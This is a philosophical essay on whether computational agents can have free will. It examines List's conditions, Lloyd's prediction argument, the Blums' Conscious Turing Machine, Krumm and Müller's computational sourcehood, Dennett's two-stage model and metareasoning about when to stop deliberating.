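Whether something is "practically infeasible" depends on who is trying to do it. Take two chess programs that play the same moves, one with readable code and the other with a neural network whose millions of weights nobody can interpret. An opponent might well predict the second program best by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. But it would be odd if the second program were free because its designers understood it less well, and odder still if it lost its free will when a researcher worked out what the weights did.

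As a realist, List can reply that the researcher's discovery would change our evidence but not the program's capacities. If we found we could explain the program just as well without treating it as an agent, we should conclude that we had been wrong to ascribe free will to it, not that it had recently stopped being free. He accepts that the case for human free will is provisional in the same way, since a better science of behaviour might some day explain what people do without referring to choices.

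He also argues that we leave out detail to find patterns, not only because we can't cope with it. A being that could track every particle would still miss something if it didn't notice what the two taxi journeys had in common. But he conceded to Carroll that the levels of description we find interesting depend partly on our goals and our size as organisms. An intelligent being at a very different scale might pick out other patterns.

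In the same interview he argued mathematically that some high-level properties cannot be described in low-level terms at all. Any language we can write down has only countably many expressions, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a physical system has infinitely many possible micro-states, there are uncountably many sets of those states, which is too many to number. Each set corresponds to a possible high-level property, so almost all such properties have no description in the low-level language, and no amount of intelligence could supply one. The properties that interest psychologists would be among the exceptions only by luck.

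The argument doesn't apply to a digital computer described bit by bit. A memory of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> states and 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> sets of states, so three bits give 8 states and 256 sets. For a real computer, the lists of states and sets would be far too long to write out, but they would be finite. The obstacle to explaining a program by its bits is therefore practical, as the objector suspected. List can still say that a billion lines of bit patterns explain nothing, even if they are complete. This is plausible, but it relies on a view about what makes a good explanation, which doesn't follow from the mathematics.

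Realism also limits what List can conclude about the chess computer. If the intentional stance is only an indicator of agency, then being able to explain the computer without it doesn't prove that the computer lacks agency. List can say that we have no good reason to ascribe free will to the computer, but he would need a further argument to show that it has none.

### Free will or functional autonomy?

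The most direct objection to applying List's account to machines is in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari accept his three conditions as necessary but deny that they are sufficient. They argue that the conditions describe *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without a human intervening at each step. Self-driving cars have it, and so do language models in routine tasks. On their view, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values, and moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

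They worry that calling functional autonomy "free will" would help companies avoid blame. A developer whose product caused harm could say that "the system decided, not us". The danger is real, but the excuse doesn't follow from List's account, since he holds that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. Even if a program were responsible, its makers could be responsible too, just as a company's directors may share the blame when the company poisons a river.

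They seem to misread List when they also criticize him for rejecting emergence and for treating agent-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he calls free will an emergent, higher-level phenomenon and defends the claim that mental states cause actions.

They have a better case when they cite experiments on what ordinary people think. In work by Joshua Shepherd, people ascribed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious, and work by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues links these judgements to emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. These findings count against List's claim that his conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will, because they suggest that common sense demands more. They can't settle what free will is, since most people could be mistaken about it.

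Their condition on goals also bears on depth. A chess program that looks twelve moves ahead instead of four is no closer to examining whether winning is worthwhile. On this view, examining its own goals is the only one of the four kinds of depth that could take a system beyond functional autonomy. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari add that a system can't do this in the required sense without consciousness and emotions, because caring about values involves feeling. This separate claim is harder to establish. A dispatch program could compare its rule of counting every minute equally with a more general aim of saving lives, and change the rule, without feeling anything about either. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari could reply that saving lives is then the program's ultimate goal, which it has never questioned.

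## Does freedom lie in the time a decision takes to compute?

List doesn't require a free agent to be unpredictable, and neither he nor McCarthy treats running time as important in itself. Other writers start from the fact that computing a decision takes time, so the agent doesn't know the result until the computation ends, and often nobody else does either. The physicist Seth Lloyd thinks this explains why agents feel free. The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum think it explains what a machine may rightly claim while it deliberates. The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller think speed is irrelevant, and ask whether anyone could predict what an agent will do without recreating it.

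### Why no program can predict every decider

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) models a decider as a program that receives a problem and answers yes, answers no, or runs forever. Any process that a computer could in principle simulate counts as a decider. Lloyd thinks a computer could in principle simulate the known laws of physics, so the model also covers people, and a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. Like the hard incompatibilists, he thinks adding chance would not make a decider any freer.

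Lloyd argues that no program can predict what every decider will do with every problem. He adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Programs are just text, so we can number them, and we can number the problems too. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect predictor. Given the numbers of a decider and a problem, it always returns the correct result: "yes", "no" or "never". We could then write a contrary decider that handles problem number *k* as follows:

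1. It runs the predictor to find out what decider *k* does with problem *k*.
2. If the result is "yes", it answers no.
3. If the result is "no" or "never", it answers yes.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **never** | no |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | yes |

The contrary decider reverses the entries on the diagonal, in bold, so it differs from every decider in the list in at least one place. But it is a program, so it must be in the list, say at number 57. When it receives problem 57, it runs the predictor on decider 57, which is itself, and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the predictor isn't perfect.

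Every predictor fails on some decider, but it doesn't follow that any one decider defeats them all, because the contrary decider is built around a particular predictor and a different one might get it right. Some deciders are easy to predict, such as one that always answers yes. Lloyd accepts that many decisions are predictable, and adds that no general method can sort these from the rest.

The argument also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no further input has only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. So whether a real computer will ever answer is computable, even if the computation would take longer than anyone could wait.

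### Deciders with a deadline

Lloyd recognizes that real agents have limited time to decide. If the dog hasn't decided to flee by a certain point, it has to fight. In his second model, each decider gets a limited number of steps, T, which depends on the lengths of its program and its problem, and failing to answer within T steps counts as a no. We can now predict the decision by running the decider for T steps, but this takes as long as the decision itself.

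Lloyd uses a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 to argue that no general method of prediction, however clever, can always finish within T steps. If a general predictor always finished in time, then a contrary decider that ran it and reversed the result would finish in time too. The predictor would therefore have to cover this decider, and it would be wrong about it. So any method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that the reversed answers can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than T<sup>2</sup>. With a deadline of a thousand steps, this is on the order of a million.

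Lloyd draws a much stronger conclusion, that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His theorem doesn't support this, because it is about methods that work for *every* decider, and most people only want to predict a few. His own lunch orders are a counterexample. For years he and his wife ate at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, since she could remember his past orders and didn't have to simulate his brain.

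The theorem is also about the number of steps a computation takes, not the number of seconds, so a fast enough computer could take more steps than a brain and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer presenting him with his own decision before he has reached it, and says he would find this demoralising. He still thinks the decision would have been open from the decider's point of view.

Lloyd's case is strongest when he applies it to an agent predicting itself. An agent that simulated its own deliberation to predict its decision would have to do all the work of deciding plus the work of running the simulation, so it would be quicker just to decide. But an agent can sometimes predict itself without a simulation, as Lloyd could have done by using his wife's method.

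### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd turns these results into a test that an agent gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

An agent that honestly answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. The fourth question is a check, because Lloyd thinks an agent that answers yes to all four must be lying.

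A thermostat is a decider, since it takes in the temperature and turns the furnace on or off. But it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", which are too few to hold a model of itself. A computer's operating system decides which programs run and how much memory they and the system itself get, and it can simulate other machines. Lloyd thinks it seems to meet all the criteria, although he doesn't think this makes it conscious.

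An agent can easily pass the test by cheating. A very simple device could print "yes, yes, yes, no" in reply to any four questions, and Lloyd says we needn't believe it. The same doubt applies to a language model, because it could learn the expected answers from human writing about free will without checking anything about itself.

More importantly, Lloyd's test is about whether an agent will *believe* it has free will, and he doesn't claim that the belief is true. He says compatibilists can regard his results as justifying a central feature of free will, and incompatibilists can regard them as explaining an illusion. Both could accept every theorem in his paper and still disagree about free will.

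### The Conscious Turing Machine

Blum and Blum (2022) also want to explain the feeling of freedom in a deterministic agent, but they describe the agent's internal workings in much more detail. Their paper, *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective*, presents the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model inspired by Bernard Baars's comparison of the mind to a theatre. Baars pictured conscious thoughts on a stage in front of a large audience of unconscious processes.

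In the Blums' machine, the stage is a short-term memory that holds one small piece of information at a time, which they call a chunk. The audience is a long-term memory of more than ten million processors, each with its own speciality. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a chunk, such as a question, an idea or an answer, with a score for its importance. The chunks compete in a knockout tournament, in which the probability of winning each match depends on the two chunks' scores. The winner reaches the stage, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors at once. The Blums define this broadcast as conscious awareness.

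Suppose the machine is playing chess and has only four processors, which submit "move the knight" with a score of 4, "move the bishop" with 2, "castle" with 1 and "check the clock" with 1. In the first round, the knight beats the bishop with probability 4/6. The winner carries their combined score of 6 into the final, where it beats the winner of the other pair, whose combined score is 2, with probability 6/8. The knight's chance of reaching the stage is therefore 4/6 × 6/8 = 1/2, which is its share of the total score, 4 out of 8. The Blums prove that this holds for any number of processors, as long as the scores combine by addition, so even a low-scoring chunk has some chance of becoming conscious.

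All this takes time. A tournament between ten million chunks needs 24 rounds, because 2<sup>23</sup> is less than ten million and 2<sup>24</sup> is more. Each round takes one tick, and the Blums assume about ten ticks a second. A question would need about two and a half seconds to reach the whole audience, and a reply would need as long again. (This is slow for a person, but they say that they are not trying to model the brain.)

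Some of the machine's thinking bypasses the stage. Processors whose answers are often useful to each other form direct links and can then communicate unconsciously. The Blums compare this to learning to ride a bicycle, which takes conscious thought at first and much less later.

### What the machine can rightly claim

In their paper on free will, Blum and Blum give separate definitions of free will, the feeling of free will and the exercise of free will:

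- *Free will* is the ability to violate physics. No person, animal or machine has it.
- *The feeling of free will* is the conscious thinking that goes on while the machine, faced with a choice, computes the consequences and usefulness of its possible actions.
- *The exercise of free will* is the act of choosing, from two or more options, the one that the machine believes is most useful.

The Blums then say that the machine "can rightly claim to have free will" for as long as it consciously evaluates several options before committing to one. This claim is false on their own first definition. They may mean instead that the machine knows that it has at least two options, that it doesn't yet know which it will take, and that it will take whichever it judges best. All of this can be true in a deterministic world. But an incompatibilist would say that it isn't enough for free will, and the Blums'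 first definition seems to imply the same.

Their earlier paper on consciousness avoids this problem by defining free will as the freedom to compute the consequences of different courses of action, as far as the available resources allow, and to choose the one that best suits one's goals. Under this definition, the machine's claim is true. The definition is close to McCarthy's but adds limits on time, memory and information.

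The Blums reject Lloyd's view that unpredictability generates the feeling. They agree that the machine doesn't consciously know its final decision until it has made it, but they say the feeling comes from recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take further computation. A simple case supports them. If someone sets a computer to find the trillionth digit of pi, neither has the answer in advance, but nobody would think the computer was free to choose the digit, because it has no options.

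Neither explanation covers every case, though. A woman who decided weeks ago to accept a job may feel free as she signs the contract. She can predict what she'll do, so Lloyd's explanation doesn't apply, and she has stopped weighing her options, so the Blums' doesn't either.

The Blums also explain why a decision can seem to come from nowhere. Most of the processors' work never reaches the stage. If someone asks the machine why it chose a move, it can report only the part of its thinking that it broadcast, and it has to say "I don't know" or "I don't remember" about the rest. They think the machine can still take credit for the decision, because the decision came from inside it.

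The Blums call a deliberation autonomous when the machine decides on the basis of what it knows, even if it knows that one of its options carries a risk of pain or death. So a machine that gives in to a threat still decides autonomously. This fits the case of a robbery victim, who weighs her options before handing over her purse. But we wouldn't blame her for handing it over, so autonomy in this sense is not enough for blame.

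A deliberation is *not* autonomous when an outside operator controls the machine's decisions so that it can't do otherwise. The operator could do this by installing a processor whose chunks have infinite weight and therefore always win. The Blums' example is Robby the Robot in the film *Forbidden Planet*, who has a kind of seizure whenever he tries to do something forbidden. But in a deterministic world, no machine can do otherwise given its exact state, so the Blums must mean something weaker, perhaps that with the extra processor installed, nothing else the machine knows can affect what it does.

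### Does predicting John require another John?

Stephen Wolfram had suggested before Lloyd that free will appears to exist because many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without working through every step. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept Selmer Bringsjord's objection to Wolfram that if someone's will is *apparently* free, it hardly follows that it is in fact free. They think Lloyd's argument has the same limitation, and look for a property of computations that bears on actual freedom.

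In *Free Agency and Determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2023) introduce their property with a story about John, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment in perfect detail, put the data into a powerful computer and lock it in a safe. The computer correctly predicts that he'll make the omelette. The scientists then tell him that his thoughts that morning made no difference, because the computer got the answer from his physical state the night before.

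Krumm and Müller conclude that the speed of a prediction is irrelevant to freedom, because John should be equally worried, or equally unworried, whether the computer finished before breakfast or a week later. John's worry should depend instead on whether the computer had to go through something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. If it found the answer by some unrelated method, he has reason to worry that his thoughts were not the source of his choice. If every successful prediction has to reproduce those thoughts, he can say that the safe contained another version of him, and that he was the source of the decision in both places.

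They call this property computational sourcehood. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program from a description of it. They conjecture that for a large class of programs, every universal machine running one of them must, on most inputs, pass through copies of that program's successive states.

### Which definitions of sourcehood survive?

Standard universal machines do work in this way. Krumm and Müller go through a textbook design by Frederick Hennie, which repeatedly looks up the simulated program's current state, finds the matching instruction and carries it out. But the conjecture covers every possible universal machine, including ones that nobody would normally build, so they need an exact definition of what it means for one machine to contain the steps of another. Their basic condition is:

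`C_T(x, t) = φ(C_U(p_T x, τ(t)))`

Here `C_T(x, t)` is the complete state of program T after *t* steps on input *x*. The universal machine U receives `p_T`, a description of T, followed by the same input. By its own step `τ(t)`, U should have reached a state that the function φ maps to `C_T(x, t)`.

Krumm and Müller's first version of the conjecture requires this of every program, and it fails. Consider a program that takes an input of *n* bits, computes the 2<sup>*n*</sup>th prime number, and then stops without printing anything. With an input of 20 bits, it finds the 1,048,576th prime and discards it. We could build a universal machine that recognises this program and stops at once, also without printing anything. So they limit the conjecture to a large class of programs that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient.

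They then have to decide which reading functions to allow.

| Reading functions allowed | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only exact copying | A machine counts as simulating only machines that match it step for step |
| Every function that a program can compute | A clock counts as simulating every program |
| Functions whose running time is proportional to the amount of data they read | The clock still counts |
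| Functions that are simple in an everyday sense | A machine that encrypts its simulation doesn't count |
| Functions that preserve structure | The clock doesn't count, but the definition is incomplete |

The clock is a machine that ignores its input and makes one mark on its tape at each step. A reading function can count the marks, run program T for that many steps itself, and report T's state correctly, although the clock only made marks. Allowing less time for reading doesn't solve this, because a function that has time to read *t* marks also has time to run T for *t* steps.

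Krumm and Müller's encryption example shows the opposite problem. In it, a universal machine simulates every step of a program but encrypts the parts of its memory that it isn't using, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute. They argue informally that no simple function could read the program's full state from this machine, even though the machine goes through all the program's steps. So a simple reading function is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real simulation.

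Krumm and Müller settle on functions that preserve structure. If two states of the simulated program are close, for example differing in only one bit, the corresponding states of the universal machine should be close too. Hennie's machine meets this requirement, because changing one bit of the simulated program's memory changes only a few bits of the machine's own memory. The clock does not, because two almost identical states may correspond to very different times. However, Krumm and Müller have no general definition of "close", and they leave the conjecture unproved.

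Even a proof of sourcehood would not establish free will. Krumm and Müller expect a wide range of computations to be their own sources, and most of these would not be agents. A detailed weather simulation, for example, might be its own source. They say they are studying one aspect of free agency, and they set aside blame and conscious deliberation.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) proposes "enhanced computational sourcehood", which adds conditions such as the agent's ability to tell which features of its surroundings matter to its goals. It connects autonomy to undecidability, which means that no program can answer a given question in every case. The paper also denies that any AI system can have genuine agency, and treats sourcehood in a machine as only a simulation of it. That denial relies on Johannes Jaeger's separate argument that algorithms can't produce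 agency. It doesn't follow from Krumm and Müller's idea, which they define for programs.

### One step and a million steps

Long computation does not by itself make an agent free. Three invented deciders show why a decider that runs for a million steps need not have a better claim to freedom than one that stops after a single step.

| Decider | Steps | Is there a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its answer from a stored table of a million random answers | 1 | No |
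| Counts to a million, then answers yes | 1,000,000 | Yes: say "yes" at once |
| Squares the problem number a million times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time, and answers yes if the last remainder is odd | 1,000,000 | Only for someone who knows the factors of N |

The first decider stops after one step, counting a retrieval as a step, so nobody can predict its answer in fewer. Anyone who wanted to predict all its answers would also need the whole table, because random answers have no pattern. The second decider is easy to predict, even though it takes a million times as long.

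For the third, suppose that N is a 600-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Without those primes, nobody knows a much faster way to get the answer than doing the million squarings, but a predictor who has them needs only a few thousand multiplications. So the difficulty of predicting this decider depends on what the predictor knows as well as on the decider.

We can't infer anything about these deciders individually from Lloyd's theorem, since it concerns methods that work for all deciders. They would all fail his test at the third question because none has a model of itself. An agent probably needs more than one step to model itself, so passing may require a computation of some length, but counting to a million doesn't produce a self-model.

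The Blums hold that none of the three feels or exercises free will, because none has options to evaluate. Deliberation time matters more for a Conscious Turing Machine. If it had to act within one tick, it couldn't get the question "which move should I make?" onto its stage. If it deliberated for a million ticks, or about 28 hours, it could claim free will the whole time, provided that it kept consciously weighing its options. It couldn't claim free will if it left the work to linked processors that never used the stage. The Blums don't say that its claim is any better in the last hour than in the first.

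Krumm and Müller's conjecture doesn't favour longer computations either. It excludes inefficient programs like the counting decider. The table decider may be too trivial to include, though anything that predicted it would have to contain a copy of its answers. The conjecture also covers every universal machine, including one that has the factors of N built in and could take the shortcut whenever it recognised the squaring decider. This undermines that decider's otherwise good claim to sourcehood. Krumm and Müller noted in their preprint that the programs that resist shortcuts may vary from one universal machine to another. John might then be the source of his breakfast choice relative to some predictors and not others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sourcehood is a fact about John.

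### Being hard to predict is not being in control

Even if someone found a decider whose decisions no shortcut could compute, an incompatibilist would still object that its program and earlier state fix what it will do. Clech (2026) writes in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, "An expensive determination is still a determination." He defends a demanding kind of agency, in which earlier causes don't settle what the agent does and the act is attributable to the agent. A deterministic program fails the first condition however long it takes to run. Being undetermined isn't enough for him either, because the result of a coin toss isn't attributable to the agent.

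Compatibilists don't accept Clech's first condition, but they have their own reason to doubt that unpredictability makes an agent free, because being in control often makes people easier to predict. If a friend has never broken a promise, we can be fairly sure that she'll keep the next one, because she governs what she does. A man with a severe tic may be much harder to predict, but his tic is a failure of control.

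The squaring decider is harder to predict than either of them, but it controls nothing in the relevant sense. It doesn't represent what would happen if it answered yes, and no reason to answer no could change its answer. If someone publishes the factors of N, the decider will become easy to predict but will work exactly as it did before, so it would be strange to say it had lost any freedom.

Lloyd could reply that he set out to explain a feeling, which doesn't depend on whether the agent is really in control. Krumm and Müller could reply that their argument relies on what a prediction must contain, not on how hard it is to make. Both replies are fair, but an agent can not know its next decision, and be impossible to predict without a complete copy, and still be unable to act differently for a good reason. The two-step ambulance dispatcher is easy to predict by hand, yet it changes its decision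 when the waiting times change. In that respect, it has more of what compatibilists want from a free agent than a program that spends hours squaring numbers.

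## Does it matter what ends the deliberation?

An agent that responds to reasons has to stop weighing them at some point. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian mention a kind of chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. No real agent can deliberate that long, so every real agent has a stopping rule, which is whatever determines when it stops deliberating and acts.

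The two-step ambulance dispatcher stops after two steps because its programmer set that limit. Another version might stop when it estimates that more thought would add more time to the callers' wait than it would save. A third might roll a die after each step and stop on a six, so it would take six steps on average, regardless of who was waiting. A fourth might continue until a human operator pressed "send now". Even if these programs weighed options in the same way, they could send different ambulances because they would stop with different information. The version that judges for itself when to stop may seem to have more control over what it does.

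### Chance before the weighing

Dennett gave the end of deliberation an important role in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), although he started from a different problem. He was looking for a point in decision-making where chance could make choices undetermined, as libertarians require, without taking away the agent's control.

Dennett first considered letting chance break ties, as when a shopper reaches for one of several hundred identical cans of soup. This would do no harm, but the freedom to choose between cans is of little use without the freedom to choose whether to buy one or steal it. Introducing chance after the agent has worked out what is best would be worse, since it could only overturn that conclusion. Dennett's two-stage model therefore puts chance at the start of deliberation, where a partly random process brings considerations to mind. The agent then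 discards the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest and acts on the result.

His example is Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Considerations A to F occur to her, and on that basis she picks Swarthmore and phones to accept. Then consideration G occurs to her, and she realises it would have made her choose Chicago. If chance partly governs which considerations come to mind, then even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences couldn't have predicted her choice. But whichever job she took, she would have had an intelligible reason for it.

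Dennett thought the model's most important merit was that it made sense of our feeling that our moral decisions are our own work. If deliberation only weighed considerations supplied by nature and upbringing, the agent would be only the place where the weighing happened. He compared a decision to a proof in geometry, which a schoolchild can claim as her own in a way that she can't claim a long division, even if thousands of others have found the same proof. The model also leaves a role for moral education, which can make some considerations more likely to occur to people without fixing which ones will.

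He then admitted that none of this needs real chance. A computer's random number generator is usually a deterministic process whose output has no pattern, and it would work just as well in the first stage. So a deterministic program could have every feature of the model that Dennett found attractive. With real chance, nothing would have settled Jones's decision before she began to deliberate. An incompatibilist will care about that, but it doesn't make Jones any better able to choose well.

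In this model, it also matters when Jones stops deliberating. Suppose that on each day of deliberation, G has a 20% chance of occurring to her if it hasn't already. She has a 36% chance of thinking of it if she stops after two days, and a 79% chance if she uses the whole week. She can't make G occur to her, but she can decide how long to deliberate. Dennett suspected that such decisions often contribute more to our sense of free will than the final choice does. We stop knowing that we could have gone on and may turn out to be wrong, and we accept responsibility anyway.

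### Can Jones control what occurs to her?

The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane came up with a two-stage model independently but decided that it wasn't enough. One of his objections is that the agent doesn't fully control which considerations arise. Bob Doyle replies in Information Philosopher's *Objections to Two-Stage Models* that nobody could completely control something random, but that the agent can decide to stop generating possibilities, or to generate more if none is satisfactory.

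This reply works when the agent can see that something is wrong with her options. If Jones had disliked both jobs, she would have had a reason to keep looking. But she was satisfied with Swarthmore, and she couldn't tell from A to F that G was missing. To decide that she ought to think for longer, she would have needed another thought, such as "I haven't asked anyone who works there", and that thought would also have had to occur to her. So being able to keep deliberating gives her some control over how thorough she is, but much less over what she finds.

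Kane also wants some decisions, which he calls self-forming actions, to stay undetermined until the moment of choice. In the two-stage model, nothing is open once the last consideration has arrived. The philosopher Randolph Clarke presses the same point, arguing that if the difference between Swarthmore and Chicago depended on whether G came to mind, then something that happened to Jones made the difference, not something she did. Doyle answers that we should count the whole process, from the first consideration to the choice, as the decision. Over that longer period she could have ended up choosing Chicago, but only if G had come to mind.

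Libertarians face the same difficulty if they say that her decision to stop is the free act they are looking for. If her reasons settle that she stops on Tuesday, she could not, given those reasons, have gone on until Wednesday. If they don't settle it, it was partly luck that she stopped before G arrived. Compatibilists have an easier time, because they can ask whether she would have kept thinking if the stakes had been higher or if she had noticed a gap in what she knew. If so, her stopping responded to reasons, whether or not anything determined it.

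### A random second choice

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) says an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another choice at random. Dennett thought it would be insane to want chance at this point. In Sanchis's model, the agent first chooses by a regular rule. A switch then either leaves that choice alone or calls it into question. If the switch calls it into question, the agent picks at random from the original options plus the option of doing nothing.

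In Sanchis's example, an agent has to travel to a place less than ten kilometres away. It drives if it's raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but if something, perhaps a change of mood, trips the switch, it picks at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying put. If the switch trips on one sunny day in ten and the four options are equally likely, the agent walks on 92.5% of sunny days and does each of the other things on 2.5% of them.

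Sanchis counts McCarthy's account as a two-stage model and objects that such models credit chess programs with free will. His own model excludes an ordinary chess program, but it would include one that sometimes discarded its best move and played a random one. He says openly that anything that carries out the model's three steps has free will, with or without a brain, and that free will has no degrees. He believes that humans are the only living things that have it.

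He also defends the order of the steps. He argues that if the random choice came first and the switch then decided whether to apply the rule, sensible behaviour would depend on influences that the agent might not understand. But his own order has a similar problem. If we add his switch to the two-step dispatcher, it will compare 25 minutes with 14, choose ambulance B, and occasionally send A or nobody instead. The dispatcher will then meet his definition of free will but respond less reliably to the callers' needs. Being able to reconsider is valuable when something prompts the agent to doubt its choice, but his switch trips for no reason.

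### When is another look worth the delay?

An agent can treat stopping as a decision in its own right. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and in particular about which computations to do and when to stop. Computer scientists usually trace the modern theory to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The central quantity is the *value of computation*, which *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) bases on the agent's current beliefs, the way a computation might change them, and what the computation costs. In its simplest form, it is:

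`value of computation = expected value of the best action after computing − value of the best action now − cost of computing`

If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Suppose the dispatcher knows that a second call is coming but not where it will come from. Two places are equally likely, and a second look at the incoming data would reveal which. The table gives the total waiting time for both callers.

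| Second call comes from | Total if it sends A | Total if it sends B |
|---|---|---|
| The north | 25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| The south | 10 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Average | 17.5 minutes | 19 minutes |

Without the second look, the dispatcher should send A, because 17.5 is less than 19. If it looks and finds that the call will come from the north, it switches to B and saves 11 minutes. If the call will come from the south, it still sends A, and the look saves nothing. A 50% chance of saving 11 minutes saves 5.5 minutes on average, so the look is worth at most 5.5 minutes of delay. This assumes that only the first caller has to wait while the program deliberates. If both have to wait, each minute of deliberation adds two minutes of waiting, and the limit falls to 2.75 minutes.

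The program can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. If the chance that the call comes from the north were only 10%, the look would save 1.1 minutes on average, so a two-minute look would take longer than it saved. Once the program has established where the call is coming from, looking again has no value, because no result could change its choice. A program with a fixed three-minute limit would still take the two-minute look to save 1.1 minutes, and would skip a four-minute look that would save 5.5.

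So a metareasoning program responds to one more kind of reason than a program with a fixed limit does. Both can choose an ambulance for good reasons, but only the metareasoning program also stops deliberating for good reasons. Designers still use this approach. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which deals with programs that operate graphical interfaces, weighs benefits against drawbacks for reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. It adds that some of these activities involve more than thinking, because a program may have to act in its environment to get an observation. For example, a dispatcher that phoned the second caller would learn more but also tie up the line.

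### How long to spend deciding how long to think

Estimating the value of a second look also takes time. If the estimate takes half a minute, the program should count that time against the benefit. But then it seems the program should first have checked whether the estimate was worth half a minute, and before that, whether this check was worth making, and so on. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this regress Hamlet's problem and avoids it by accepting a less than optimal decision at the highest level. Thorstad (2022) treats the regress as a paradox about rational decision-making in general, so it isn't limited to machines.

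A program can limit the work by estimating the value of each computation separately. This can go wrong when two computations are useful only together. For example, if the second caller's address would change the choice only when combined with news of a road closure, the program would look up neither. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a fuller definition, in which the value of a computation includes what the agent could gain by continuing optimally afterwards. That definition handles the road closure correctly but is harder to calculate.

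Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should look for the best program rather than the best deliberation for each decision. They call a program bounded-optimal if it does as well as possible in its environment given the machine it runs on. The designer can then compare programs once, before any calls come in. Suppose a second look takes 2 minutes and would save 5.5 minutes on 30% of calls and nothing on the rest, and a half-minute estimate always shows whether a call is one of the 30%.

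| Program | Average saving per call |
|---|---|
| Never takes a second look | 0 |
| Always takes a second look | 0.3 × 5.5 − 2 = −0.35 minutes |
| Estimates first, then looks only when it will help | 0.3 × (5.5 − 2) − 0.5 = 0.55 minutes |

The designer should choose the program that estimates first. But if the estimate took a minute and a half, that program would lose 0.45 minutes per call, and the best program would be the one that never looks again. Neither program needs to evaluate its own stopping rule. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that at least one best program must exist, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs.

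This ends the regress by giving the last decision about stopping to someone other than the agent. People are in much the same position, so this doesn't seem to count against the program's freedom unless it also counts against theirs. Jones didn't calculate how long to spend calculating. At some level she relied on habits from her upbringing and biology. If free will required an agent to choose every stopping rule it follows, the regress would rule it out for everybody.

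### A threshold in the brain

The neuroscientist Michael Shadlen and the philosopher Adina Roskies argue in *The Neurobiology of Decision-Making and Responsibility* (2012) that how an agent stops deliberating is relevant to whether we should blame it. They begin with experiments on a simple decision. A monkey or a person watches a patch of flickering dots, some of which drift together to the left or the right, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets whenever ready.

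In monkeys, neurons in visual area MT respond to the motion at each instant. Neurons in area LIP add up the difference between the evidence for "right" and the evidence for "left", so their firing rate climbs as the evidence for one target builds up. The monkey moves its eyes about 70 milliseconds after the rate reaches a certain level. That level is the same regardless of how strong the evidence was or how fast the decision was. Shadlen and Roskies conclude that the brain commits to a choice when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold, which they call the bound.

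To see what the bound does, suppose each new piece of evidence has a 60% chance of favoring the right answer, and the decider stops as soon as one answer is ahead by a set number of pieces.

| Lead needed to stop | Average pieces of evidence used | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% |
| 6 | 25 | 92% |

Raising the lead from 3 to 6 roughly triples the time and cuts the errors from 23% to 8%. The best lead depends on how much mistakes and delays matter for a given purpose.

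Shadlen and Roskies think that noise in the brain forces us to trade accuracy against speed. If an experimenter shows a monkey the same thing three times, one of its neurons might fire 10 times, then 6, then 17. Averaging over many neurons reduces the noise only by a factor of about three, because the noise is partly shared between them, and the rest of the brain can't distinguish which spikes were noise. So an agent needs what they call a policy, a general way of handling decisions, which includes how much accuracy it will give up for speed. They don't claim that the noise itself makes anyone free.

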